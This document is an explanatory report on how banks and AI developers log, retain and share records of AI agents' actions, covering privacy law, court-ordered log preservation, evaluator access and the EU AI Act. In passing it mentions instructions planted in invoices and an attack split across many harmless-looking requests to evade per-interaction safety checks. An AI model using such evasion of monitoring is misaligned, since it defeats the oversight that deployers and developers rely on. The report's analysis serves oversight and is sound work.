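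Even a marked gap in the log can be ambiguous. Anthropic labels some turns "not_captured", but warns that this does not prove it has no record of them, because it uses the same label for content withheld under its data-handling policies. The label for unverified messages is more useful. If software on a laptop sends Anthropic an earlier answer that Anthropic cannot match to its records, the transcript marks that answer as unverified. An employee who edited Claude's earlier words to blame it for a mistake could therefore leave a trace.

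Because OpenAI's files don't change, a bank that computes a fingerprint of each file on the day it arrives can later show an auditor that nobody has altered its copy. The fingerprint doesn't show whether OpenAI left out any events when it wrote the file.

The customer can lose records too. Anthropic warns that a session's last messages may not be indexed yet when the bank collects its transcripts. If the bank's next request covers only sessions that have changed since that exact time, it can miss those messages permanently. Anthropic advises overlapping each request with the previous one by a few minutes and deleting the duplicates.

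The exports from employees' machines have other weak points. A programmer or a settings file in a shared code project can switch off Claude Code's export unless the bank locks the relevant setting. If the bank uses a script to supply the export's password and the script fails, nothing arrives until somebody repairs it. Cowork numbers its events in order, so a missing number could reveal a lost event, but the numbering restarts whenever a session resumes.

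A bank can still estimate how much is missing. It could run 300 test sessions at known times and look for them in the log. If 1% of sessions went missing at random, the chance that all 300 would appear is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so if all 300 do appear, the true loss is probably below 1% for sessions of that kind.

It can also compare the two logs, which tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose the export contains 900 sessions and Anthropic's transcripts contain 950, with 880 in both. The transcripts have missed 20 of the 900, and the export has missed 70 of the 950. If the two logs lose sessions independently, the standard estimate of the true total is

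900 × 950 ÷ 880 ≈ 972

The two logs together contain 970 different sessions, so about two are probably missing from both. The bank can match the sessions by the employee's email address and the time, which both logs record.

Neither method finds an employee who uses a personal account, because the two logs and the test don't cover that work. *AI Trust OS* says surveys consistently find that a significant share of companies' AI systems are "shadow AI", meaning that the security team does not know about them. That is weak evidence about agent logs, since a company could know about every agent it runs and still have a poor record of their actions. Tests with planted sessions at a few dozen organisations would be much better evidence. *AI Trust OS* proposes finding unknown systems by scanning the data that monitoring tools already collect, but this would miss an agent that sends nothing to those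 tools.

### What employees may reveal

Employees tell assistants things that they would not tell their managers. They might ask how a new medicine will affect their concentration, or get help wording a complaint about a supervisor or drafting a leaflet for a union meeting. A bank with 5,000 employees who each send 10 prompts a day for 250 days a year would log 12.5 million prompts a year. If one in a thousand were this sensitive, the log would gain 12,500 such prompts a year, or 75,000 over the six years for which Anthropic keeps transcripts by default.

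Employees may think they have more privacy than they do. ChatGPT lets them lock a chat with a PIN, but OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that messages from locked chats still appear in the employer's logs. Deleting a conversation in Claude's add-in for Word removes it only from the add-in, and the employer can still access the transcript. Anthropic also warns that passwords and personal data are not masked in its transcripts.

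The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids employers to process data about health or trade-union membership unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Employers must also tell staff about the monitoring and collect no more data than they need for a stated purpose. These rules are hard to follow with a prompt log, because the employer cannot know which prompts mention a diagnosis until a person or program has read them.

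In Germany, an employer also needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because the employees used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they typed. A compliance interface lets the employer see what employees type, so the same reasoning would probably support the works council's claim where one is used.

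American employers have much more freedom to monitor their own systems. New York allows electronic monitoring but requires employers to give new employees written notice of it. The National Labor Relations Act is the main limit on monitoring union activity. It protects most private-sector employees who organise or discuss their working conditions together, and it bars employers from spying on these activities. A bank that searched its prompt log for the word "union" would take a serious legal risk, even if it had collected the log for security reasons.

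### Keeping the content closed until there is a reason

One reply is that employers should routinely look only at metadata and open the content when they have cause, such as a customer's complaint. Anthropic's interface suits this quite well. A security team can have a key that opens the Activity Feed but not transcripts, while a privacy officer holds the key to the transcripts. The feed logs each use of the interface, so a works council could ask for a monthly count of transcript requests. The feed also has an event type for an Anthropic employee gaining access to the customer's data.

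But nobody can open the content unless somebody has stored it. If the bank exports only metadata and Anthropic keeps no transcript, the bank could trace Ana Costa's complaint to a database query and a sent file, but no further. "Metadata only" therefore has to mean that the content is stored but few people can read it. A shorter retention period would reduce the risk to staff. If customers usually report a misdirected statement within a month, keeping content for 90 days would leave time to investigate most cases and would reduce the number of the bank's prompts in storage from 75 million to about 3 million.

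Metadata can also reveal sensitive information. Whatever content settings the bank chooses, Cowork's export includes the employee's email address and the names of the folders they connect to a task. A folder name like "grievance against J. Smith" would reveal the subject even if the export left out the prompts. Anthropic advises customers to filter out folder names if they could be sensitive.

Cowork also lets the bank take a middle course and export the arguments of tool calls without the employee's prompts or the agent's answers. In the example, the security team would see the search for "Ana Costa" and the recipient's address. It would not see the two records that the search returned, but it could repeat the search in the bank's own database. Some private matters would still appear in the export, since a web search about a medicine is also a tool call.

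This seems a better default than pure metadata for agents that can send files or change records, because the arguments describe what the agent did to other people. For an assistant that only answers questions, the bank gains much less from them and should start with metadata. The strict rule makes little sense for an agent that runs overnight on a fixed schedule, because no employee confides in it. Its log may contain customers' data, which needs protection for other reasons, but the bank can keep the full content without reading its employees' conversations.

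## Stored records, privacy and ways to share less

A developer can hand over old records only if it kept them, and many deployers don't want their records kept. Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer processes a customer's prompts and answers and then discards them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* calls this the arrangement most regulated buyers wanted.

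Suppose a bank learns in October that its disputes agent made some strange decisions in August. If the bank's agreement with the developer stops the developer from storing conversations, the developer cannot look them up. The bank has its own copy of the prompts and answers, but not the server, filter or reasoning details. If the developer had sent these with each answer, the bank could have stored them and the developer would not have needed to keep anything. Encrypted reasoning already works this way. The conflict between privacy and record-keeping is harder to avoid for details that nobody thought to send at the time, and for patterns that appear only across many requests.

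Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic temporarily keeps hashed versions of prompts for customers that use prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text repeatedly. The zero-retention agreement does not cover Claude Code usage metrics if the customer switches them on, and it may not cover data that web searches send to other companies' websites.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

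The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copies of their articles. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. She changed her mind on 13 May, when her *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. On 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein refused to overturn the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

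According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention were exempt. A small bank on the Team plan would therefore have had its deleted chats preserved, unlike a large bank on Enterprise. OpenAI normally removes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days, but its terms make an exception for legal requirements. Willison thought the order put OpenAI at a "massive competitive disadvantage", because API customers might move to a company that could keep its promises about deletion.

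OpenAI and the publishers later agreed that the duty to preserve new data would end on 26 September 2025. Under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep preserving output from accounts linked to nearly 90 websites that the publishers named.

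The chats OpenAI eventually produced came from a different period. The publishers asked for 120 million logs in July 2025, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has complied.

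The sample consists of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the sample includes nothing from business or API customers. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), the publishers conceded that at most 0.006% of the chats, or 1,200 out of 20 million, might support their claim. The judges accepted that the other chats could still matter, for example to OpenAI's fair use defence. They thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order gave users enough privacy.

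The same reasoning could apply to business logs if they were relevant to another case, although no bank's records were handed over in this one. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises customers to make their contracts cover what a supplier keeps, for how long, and how it would produce the records in a lawsuit.

### A breach that exposed no prompts

Mixpanel, an analytics company, recorded how people used the website where OpenAI's customers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025 it discovered that an attacker had got into its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

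| Possibly taken | Not taken, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses on accounts | Prompts and answers |
| Approximate location | API requests and usage data |
| Browser and operating system | Passwords and API keys |
| Referring websites | Payment details |
| Organisation and user IDs | Government identity documents |

OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. In December it clarified that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

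Zero data retention would not have protected a bank from this breach, because the stolen data described the bank's staff, not its prompts. OpenAI warned customers about phishing. A criminal with the stolen data could, for example, email the right person at the bank, quote its real organisation ID and ask for an API key to "restore access". The breach is a good reason to treat even simple account data as sensitive.

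### How more telemetry would add to the risk

Every new feed creates another copy of the data to protect. A record of one disputed payment might end up with the developer, the cloud host, the bank, the bank's monitoring supplier and that supplier's backup service. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

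A bank's copy is also open to legal discovery. A customer who sued over a rejected claim might ask for the reasoning and filter ratings in every similar case, which would expose other customers' disputes to her lawyers. Sending telemetry to the bank instead of storing it at the developer changes who receives such a demand but doesn't remove the risk. But the records might also show that the bank had treated her fairly.

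A log can still identify people after their names are removed. Suppose the bank's 5,000 employees each send ten prompts at random times during an eight-hour day, and the log replaces each name with a code. In any given minute, about 2% of the staff, or roughly 100 people, send a prompt. Someone who knows one minute when a colleague used the assistant can narrow the log to about 100 codes. If that person knows two such minutes, about two codes other than the colleague's will match by chance. With three, the expected number of other matches falls to 0.04, so the colleague's code is almost certainly the only match. The person can then use that code to find everything else the colleague did with the assistant.

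The text can identify people too. According to *OpenAI slams court order that lets NYT read 20 million complete user chats*, OpenAI told the court that its process was not meant to remove private information that did not identify anyone. It gave the example of a Washington Post reporter using ChatGPT to help prepare an article. A reader who knew which reporter was working on the story could probably guess who wrote the prompts.

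A warning based on one customer's traffic can reveal that customer to another. Suppose a developer warns banks about a fake invoice and includes its text, which begins "Dear Northfield Bank". Every recipient now knows who received the attack. A warning that omits the name but mentions "a mortgage lender in Malta" might still leave only a few candidates. The developer can share just the planted instruction, since the attacker wrote that part, but someone has to check that it contains no customer details.

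### Keeping fewer details for less time

As with agent logs, keeping only metadata would reduce these risks but leave the bank unable to see why the agent rejected a claim. Metadata alone can also identify people, as the employee example shows.

Less precise metadata makes employees harder to identify. If the log gave only the hour of each prompt, any given hour would match about 74% of employees, and three known hours would still leave about 2,000 possible employees instead of one. The bank could then no longer match a prompt to a payment made at 14:03, so it might keep exact times in a restricted log and give analysts the rounded ones.

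Keeping records for a short time limits how much a breach or a court order can expose. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made this argument against OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. He said that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data, and should keep it no longer than necessary.

But faults can take longer than a month to explain. Anthropic published its 2025 postmortem 43 days after its routing fault began, and by then a strict 30-day limit would have removed the prompts from the first 13 days. A developer could delete prompts after 30 days but keep server labels for a year. The labels contain none of the customer's text, and banks could still use them to trace the affected answers.

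Stored records can be slow to retrieve. The Decoder reports that OpenAI estimated it would take about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million logs for the publishers, partly because the data was in an offline system. A bank investigating 20 decisions would need far fewer records, but it should agree on a delivery time with the developer before an incident.

### Logs under the deployer's own key

Developers have their own reason to want stored records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but the company's existing safety checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. An attacker could, for example, spread a hacking task over 50 requests that each looked harmless.

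Anthropic initially responded by restricting zero retention. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' retention for certain models, including on other companies' clouds. *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* confirms that this applies to Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic has authorised an exception. Amazon's cloud marks these models as unavailable to customers whose settings forbid sharing data with the developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

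Both companies then developed ways to check stored conversations without holding readable copies. Anthropic calls its system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI calls its Private Safety Processing.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and answers are | Who receives a misuse alert |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API retention | With the developer, usually for 30 days | The developer |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere at the developer after the request | The developer, from one interaction at a time |
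| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage, under its own keys | The customer |

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI will receive a narrowly defined safety signal but not the underlying text. Anthropic's version sends the signal to the customer, and Help Net Security notes that nobody at Anthropic reads it. This makes Anthropic's system a form of telemetry for deployers. A bank, for example, would get warnings about patterns in its own traffic that it might have missed, but it would need staff to investigate them.

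Banks helped to shape this arrangement. In a statement on Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, an industry group says eight of its members worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see and when a person could look. Any agreement on stored telemetry would need to cover these main points. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, starting with eligible customers, according to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

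Encrypting a stored log with the bank's key protects it from a thief who copies the file and from a developer's employee who has no permission to open it. It doesn't hide the prompt from the developer's systems while the model is processing it, because the model has to read the text. If the bank loses the key, nobody can read the log. If the bank refuses to unlock the log after a fault, the developer's engineers may be unable to reproduce the problem.

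The bank also depends on the developer to keep offering the arrangement. In *Your data*, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for zero data retention. It also requires customers that combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing to set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. This would be easier for a large bank than a small one.

### Counts instead of conversations

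A developer can report patterns across many customers by publishing totals and keeping the conversations to itself. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small. A developer could use the same method to tell banks that instructions planted in invoices had become more common that month.

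The minimum group size is a serious drawback for warnings. If the system reports only attacks seen at 20 or more customers, it won't warn anyone about a new attack that has reached only two, when a warning would prevent the most harm. The bank also cannot check how the developer formed the groups. The publishers had a similar reason to reject OpenAI's offer to search the chats for them, since OpenAI would have controlled what the search found.

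Totals can still leak information about individual customers. Suppose a developer reports that 12 customers suffered a certain attack. A new bank then joins the service, nothing changes for the other customers, and the next report gives 13. Anyone who knew when the bank joined could work out that it had suffered the attack.

Differential privacy limits what published totals can reveal about any one record by adding random noise to each total. The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy but noisier totals. At an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7.

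The usual method for a count is Laplace noise, which is most often close to zero and equally likely to raise or lower the total. If one record can change the count by at most 1, the standard deviation of the noise is

√2 ÷ epsilon

At an epsilon of 1 this is about 1.4, whatever the size of the count:

| True count | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Chance that the published figure is wrong by at least half |
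|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5% | Practically zero |
| 10 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 70% | 37% |

Despite the noise, a department with 40 flagged prompts would still get a useful figure, but a small team with two would not. Rare failures would also be hard to detect. Out of 100 types of fault that had not occurred, about seven would get a published count of 2 or more from noise alone, so staff could not tell two real failures from none.

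The developer must add more noise to hide all of a customer's requests instead of just one. If each customer could contribute up to ten requests to the count, the standard deviation would be 14, or 35% of a count of 40. Repeated reports also require more noise, because each one reveals a little more. To keep the total epsilon for a year of weekly reports at 1, simple accounting allows 1/52 for each report. Even when hiding only one request, the standard deviation is then about 74, which is larger than the count. More sophisticated accounting can reduce this, but weekly figures on rare events would remain imprecise.

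Differential privacy therefore suits broad trends among a developer's other customers. Adding noise to a server label or filter notice would be pointless, because the bank needs to know exactly what happened to its own request.

### When both sides have something to hide

A bank might want to test a hosted model on 500 solved fraud cases without showing them to the developer. If the developer trained its next model on 100 of them, the test would become misleading. Suppose the new model gets all 100 right from memory and 80% of the other 400. Its score is

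0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80% = 84%

although it is still only 80% accurate on cases it has not seen. Meanwhile, the developer wants to be sure that the bank isn't using its test to copy the model or probe the filters, and it could check this most easily by reading the bank's prompts.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. In their terms, each party has a private set of information, P, and a set that it requires from the other, R. For a model owner M and an evaluator E, the problem exists when

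P(M) overlaps with R(E), and P(E) overlaps with R(M)

They write about outside evaluators, but a bank that tests a model has much the same needs. They point out that evaluators have to trust a developer who says it isn't logging their tests, and that it is unclear whether anyone could verify a zero-retention promise. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not run their fully private set through the API.

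A trusted intermediary could run the bank's test on the developer's model and give the bank only the results. This needs no new technology, but both sides would have to accept the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Cryptography offers less at present. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. However, the auditing schemes Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume the developer can see the whole audit, and the researchers knew of no work on proving that an API operator keeps no logs.

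A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to look inside. The developer and the bank would first agree on a test program, and the hardware would issue a signed statement that it was running only that program. The developer would then send in its encrypted model and the bank its encrypted cases, and only the agreed scores would come out. Researchers have demonstrated this, but Bucknall and colleagues describe the work as an early proof of concept. The demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, so it does not show that the method works for a commercial model in service.

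Secrecy can also make a test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's view that it could have helped an outside group, now called METR, find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the group's methods. They accept the trade-off but think giving evaluators more information about the model would provide much of the same benefit while preserving their independence.

### Graded access for outside evaluators

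Outside evaluators already test commercial models, usually through an interface the developer controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, so that everyone knows what an evaluator could see.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
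| AL1 | Prompts and answers, sometimes with reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A large increase in abilities |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

Longer access also lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat them when something goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations of other models have lasted more than 20 working days.

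Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could leak a weakness in a safety classifier, use log-probabilities to work out the model's size, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and document rooms on the developer's premises. They think these measures can probably control the risks but would take up staff time. They are less optimistic about enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs in the near term, because both must become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably at scale.

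Graded access could help small banks in particular. One evaluator could examine a safety classifier's thresholds under a confidentiality agreement, then tell every bank how often the classifier blocked honest fraud victims. No bank would need to see the thresholds or negotiate its own access. But the finding would apply only to the version and settings tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about its design. If the developer put this ID in the evaluator's report and on every response, a bank could check that it was using the tested version, though it would still have to trust the developer to apply the ID honestly.

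## What European law makes developers disclose

A bank gets a model ID or a refusal category only if the developer chooses to send it or has signed a contract that requires it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 also requires developers to give documentation to the companies that build on their models, but it does not currently require them to share data about individual requests.

The Act calls the developer the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A bank that builds its own agent on the model is the provider of an AI system, and it also becomes a deployer when it uses the agent. A bank that buys a finished agent is normally only a deployer. The developer must give its documentation to companies that build systems, so a bank that buys an agent has to get the information from the vendor.

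The Act also sets stricter duties for systems with high-risk uses, a list that includes recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Settling card disputes is probably not on the list, so these duties would not help the bank with an agent that does that. They would help if the bank used an agent to screen job applicants.

### What companies that build on a model must receive

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to "keep up-to-date and make available" documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. This requirement on developers took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*.

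The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

- the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can go into
- its release date, licence, distribution methods and rules on acceptable use
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software, and the versions of relevant software
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
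- the tools and instructions a company needs to integrate it
- the data behind its training and testing, including where the data came from

A developer can write all of this information once per model version. The item on software versions comes closest to describing the serving configuration, but it covers software "related to the use" of the model, which a developer could take to mean the customer's software and not the developer's own servers.

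The item on architecture and parameters is more surprising, since OpenAI refused to publish these facts about GPT-4. The Act entitles a company building on a model to this information unless the developer can rely on trade secret protection, but it does not require the developer to publish it.

Article 53 sets no deadline for updating the documentation and doesn't explicitly require the developer to tell customers about a change. Even promptly updated documentation might not have revealed the faults in how Anthropic served its models in August 2025, because a description of the models themselves could have stayed accurate all month.

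Developers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, commit to keeping model documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on their models. The Code provides a standard form for this documentation. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories may need to take new technology into account when they provide information, but "without exceeding the Commitments" in the chapter. A bank therefore could not use this passage to demand live data.

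### Written agreements with suppliers

High-risk systems have stricter rules. Under Article 25(4), a bank that builds a high-risk agent must agree in writing with each supplier on the information, technical access and other assistance the bank needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* now lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide. Before July 2026 the list did not mention models, so they were covered only if they counted as "components".

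This is the best legal basis in the Act for requesting telemetry, because "technical access" could include a feed of data. But the supplier only has to provide what is necessary for compliance, which the Act does not define further. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms.

Article 25(2) covers a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. If a bank buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original provider has to cooperate with it. The amended text specifies that cooperation includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk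 one, and a clear sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

### Logs and instructions for use

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and explain how to collect and interpret its logs.

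According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must use the instructions to monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and promptly tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. US supervisors similarly treat AI as part of a bank's wider risk management.

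The main gap is that deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company building a high-risk system typically has no access to logs from a model it reaches through an API. The bank must therefore keep its agent's prompts and tool calls, but it does not have to keep the developer's record of which server handled a request or which classifier intervened.

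### What applies now and what the Omnibus postponed

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
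|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on a model (Article 53 and Annex XII) | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Logs, instructions, supplier agreements and monitoring for listed uses such as recruitment (Articles 12, 13, 19, 25 and 26) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities they needed. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says the duties on general-purpose models still apply. Its list of 11 changes omits the amendments to Article 25, so a bank that relied on the guide could miss the new wording on suppliers.

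High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the new requirements as long as their design does not change significantly. The relevant recital does not specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change. If it does, a bank could lose its exemption because the developer replaced the model behind an alias. The bank would then need a change notice to know whether the new requirements applied to it.

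### An agent with many suppliers

Schnurr wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series it appeared in, though CERRE says the views are his own. Apple and Microsoft supply technology that other companies build on, so they would benefit from narrow duties on suppliers. The paper dates from June 2026, before the Omnibus took effect.

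Schnurr uses three scenarios to test Article 25(4):

- A company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose product, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which itself uses another company's model.
- A company reaches a model through a cloud host, retrains it on data from a specialist supplier and connects it to documents that keep changing.
- A company uses an agent that coordinates several smaller agents, each with its own model, and calls outside services such as search engines while it works.

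The written agreements are hardest to arrange for agents. If a bank uses an agent to analyse job applications, the bank may not know which companies supply the agent's models, and a search engine may not know that a high-risk system is using its results, because the connection exists only while the agent runs. A written agreement between them is hardly practical. Schnurr leaves open whether the law exempts such services. The exception for open-source suppliers would not normally cover them, because a free service is not the same as open-source software.

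He also finds it unclear how information should reach the bank. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the company responsible for the high-risk system and each supplier. If 50 banks each built a high-risk system on the same vendor's agent, and the vendor depended on six other suppliers, every bank would need seven agreements:

50 × 7 = 350

Schnurr prefers a chain, in which each bank has an agreement with the vendor and the vendor has agreements with its own suppliers:

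50 + 6 = 56

This is much more practical, especially for small banks, but a chain can be slow. If a warning passed from the developer to a cloud host, then the vendor, then the bank, with each handover taking three days, it would arrive after nine days, too late to help during the worst week of Anthropic's routing fault. The law also largely leaves undefined what a supplier further up the chain would owe the vendor, as Schnurr acknowledges.

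He would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use. These limits would protect a search engine from duties it could not have foreseen. But they would also let a model developer avoid any direct duty to the bank by selling through a vendor, and the bank would then depend on how well the vendor had negotiated.

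Schnurr distinguishes "push", in which the supplier sends information unprompted, from "pull", in which the customer asks for it. A telemetry contract would need push for model updates, because the bank doesn't know to ask about them, and pull for investigations, because the developer doesn't know which of the bank's decisions went wrong.

The Act is particularly weak on incidents. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident but places no separate duty on suppliers to help. The bank can insist on help only as far as Article 25(4) covers it, and Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may fail when it matters most. Supervision is also divided, since a national authority would normally oversee the bank's own agent while the Commission oversees the general-purpose model inside it.

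### Which signals the law covers

No court has yet applied the high-risk duties, so the ratings in the third column are an interpretation of the law's text. The table assumes that a bank builds its own agent on a hosted model.

| Signal from the developer | Any agent, now | High-risk agent, from December 2027 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of abilities, limits and training data | Required | Required | Article 53 and Annex XII |
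| Notice that the model has changed | Arguably required | Arguably required | Documentation must stay up to date, and a high-risk provider must manage new risks |
| Server or configuration label | Not required | Arguably required | It could help to trace a risk |
| Token probabilities | Not required | Not required | The bank can measure accuracy by grading answers |
| Reasoning text | Not required | Not required | The bank can usually comply without it |
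| Notice of a block or rerouting | Not required | Arguably required | Rerouting can change the agent's accuracy |
| Record of the agent's work on the developer's servers | Not required | Arguably required | The system must log relevant events |
| Stored records after an incident | Not required | Arguably required | The bank must investigate |
| Warnings from other customers' traffic | Not required | Arguably required | The same attack may threaten the bank's agent |

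The bank has the strongest claim to records of work done on the developer's servers. If an agent runs code there to compare job applicants, the bank cannot record that work itself, and without the developer's record the log would omit part of the decision. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share relevant logs when the bank suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring, and that they report serious incidents in other systems that use the same model. Those reports would give the bank some of the warnings it cannot produce itself. Both suggestions are proposals for discussion and are not settled law.

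The case for a server label is weaker. The bank has to show that its agent performs consistently, but the developer could reply that the bank can show this by testing. A label would make the tests much cheaper, but that may not make it "necessary". The claim to stored records has a different problem, since a developer with a zero-retention agreement may have nothing to hand over, and Article 25 does not oblige it to keep anything.

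Article 53, Annex XII and the Code's documentation commitment do not call for data on each request. Articles 12 and 26 cover records of a running system, but do not clearly give the bank a right to the developer's copy. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. It could use that guidance to settle which of the developer's logs a bank needs.

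### How trade secrets limit disclosure

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A model's raw reasoning is a strong candidate, since rivals could use it to train their own models. A version change that the developer has already announced is not secret. A meaningless server code such as "K7" would be hard to defend as a trade secret, although a description of the servers it refers to might well qualify.

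Article 53 requires disclosure "without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer might cite this to withhold the number of parameters, even though Annex XII lists it. The bank could reply that the developer can disclose a secret under a confidentiality agreement and still protect it. Article 53 partly supports this reading, because it applies the Act's confidentiality rules to any information obtained under the article, "including trade secrets". The text does not make clear when a developer may refuse to disclose the information at all.

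For high-risk systems, Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in the situations described in paragraphs 2 and 3, but it doesn't mention the written agreements in paragraph 4. A bank could therefore argue that a supplier must provide whatever is necessary, even trade secrets. But Schnurr points to Recital 88, part of the Act's introduction, which says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rules, so a developer would have a good argument, but not one that is certain to succeed.

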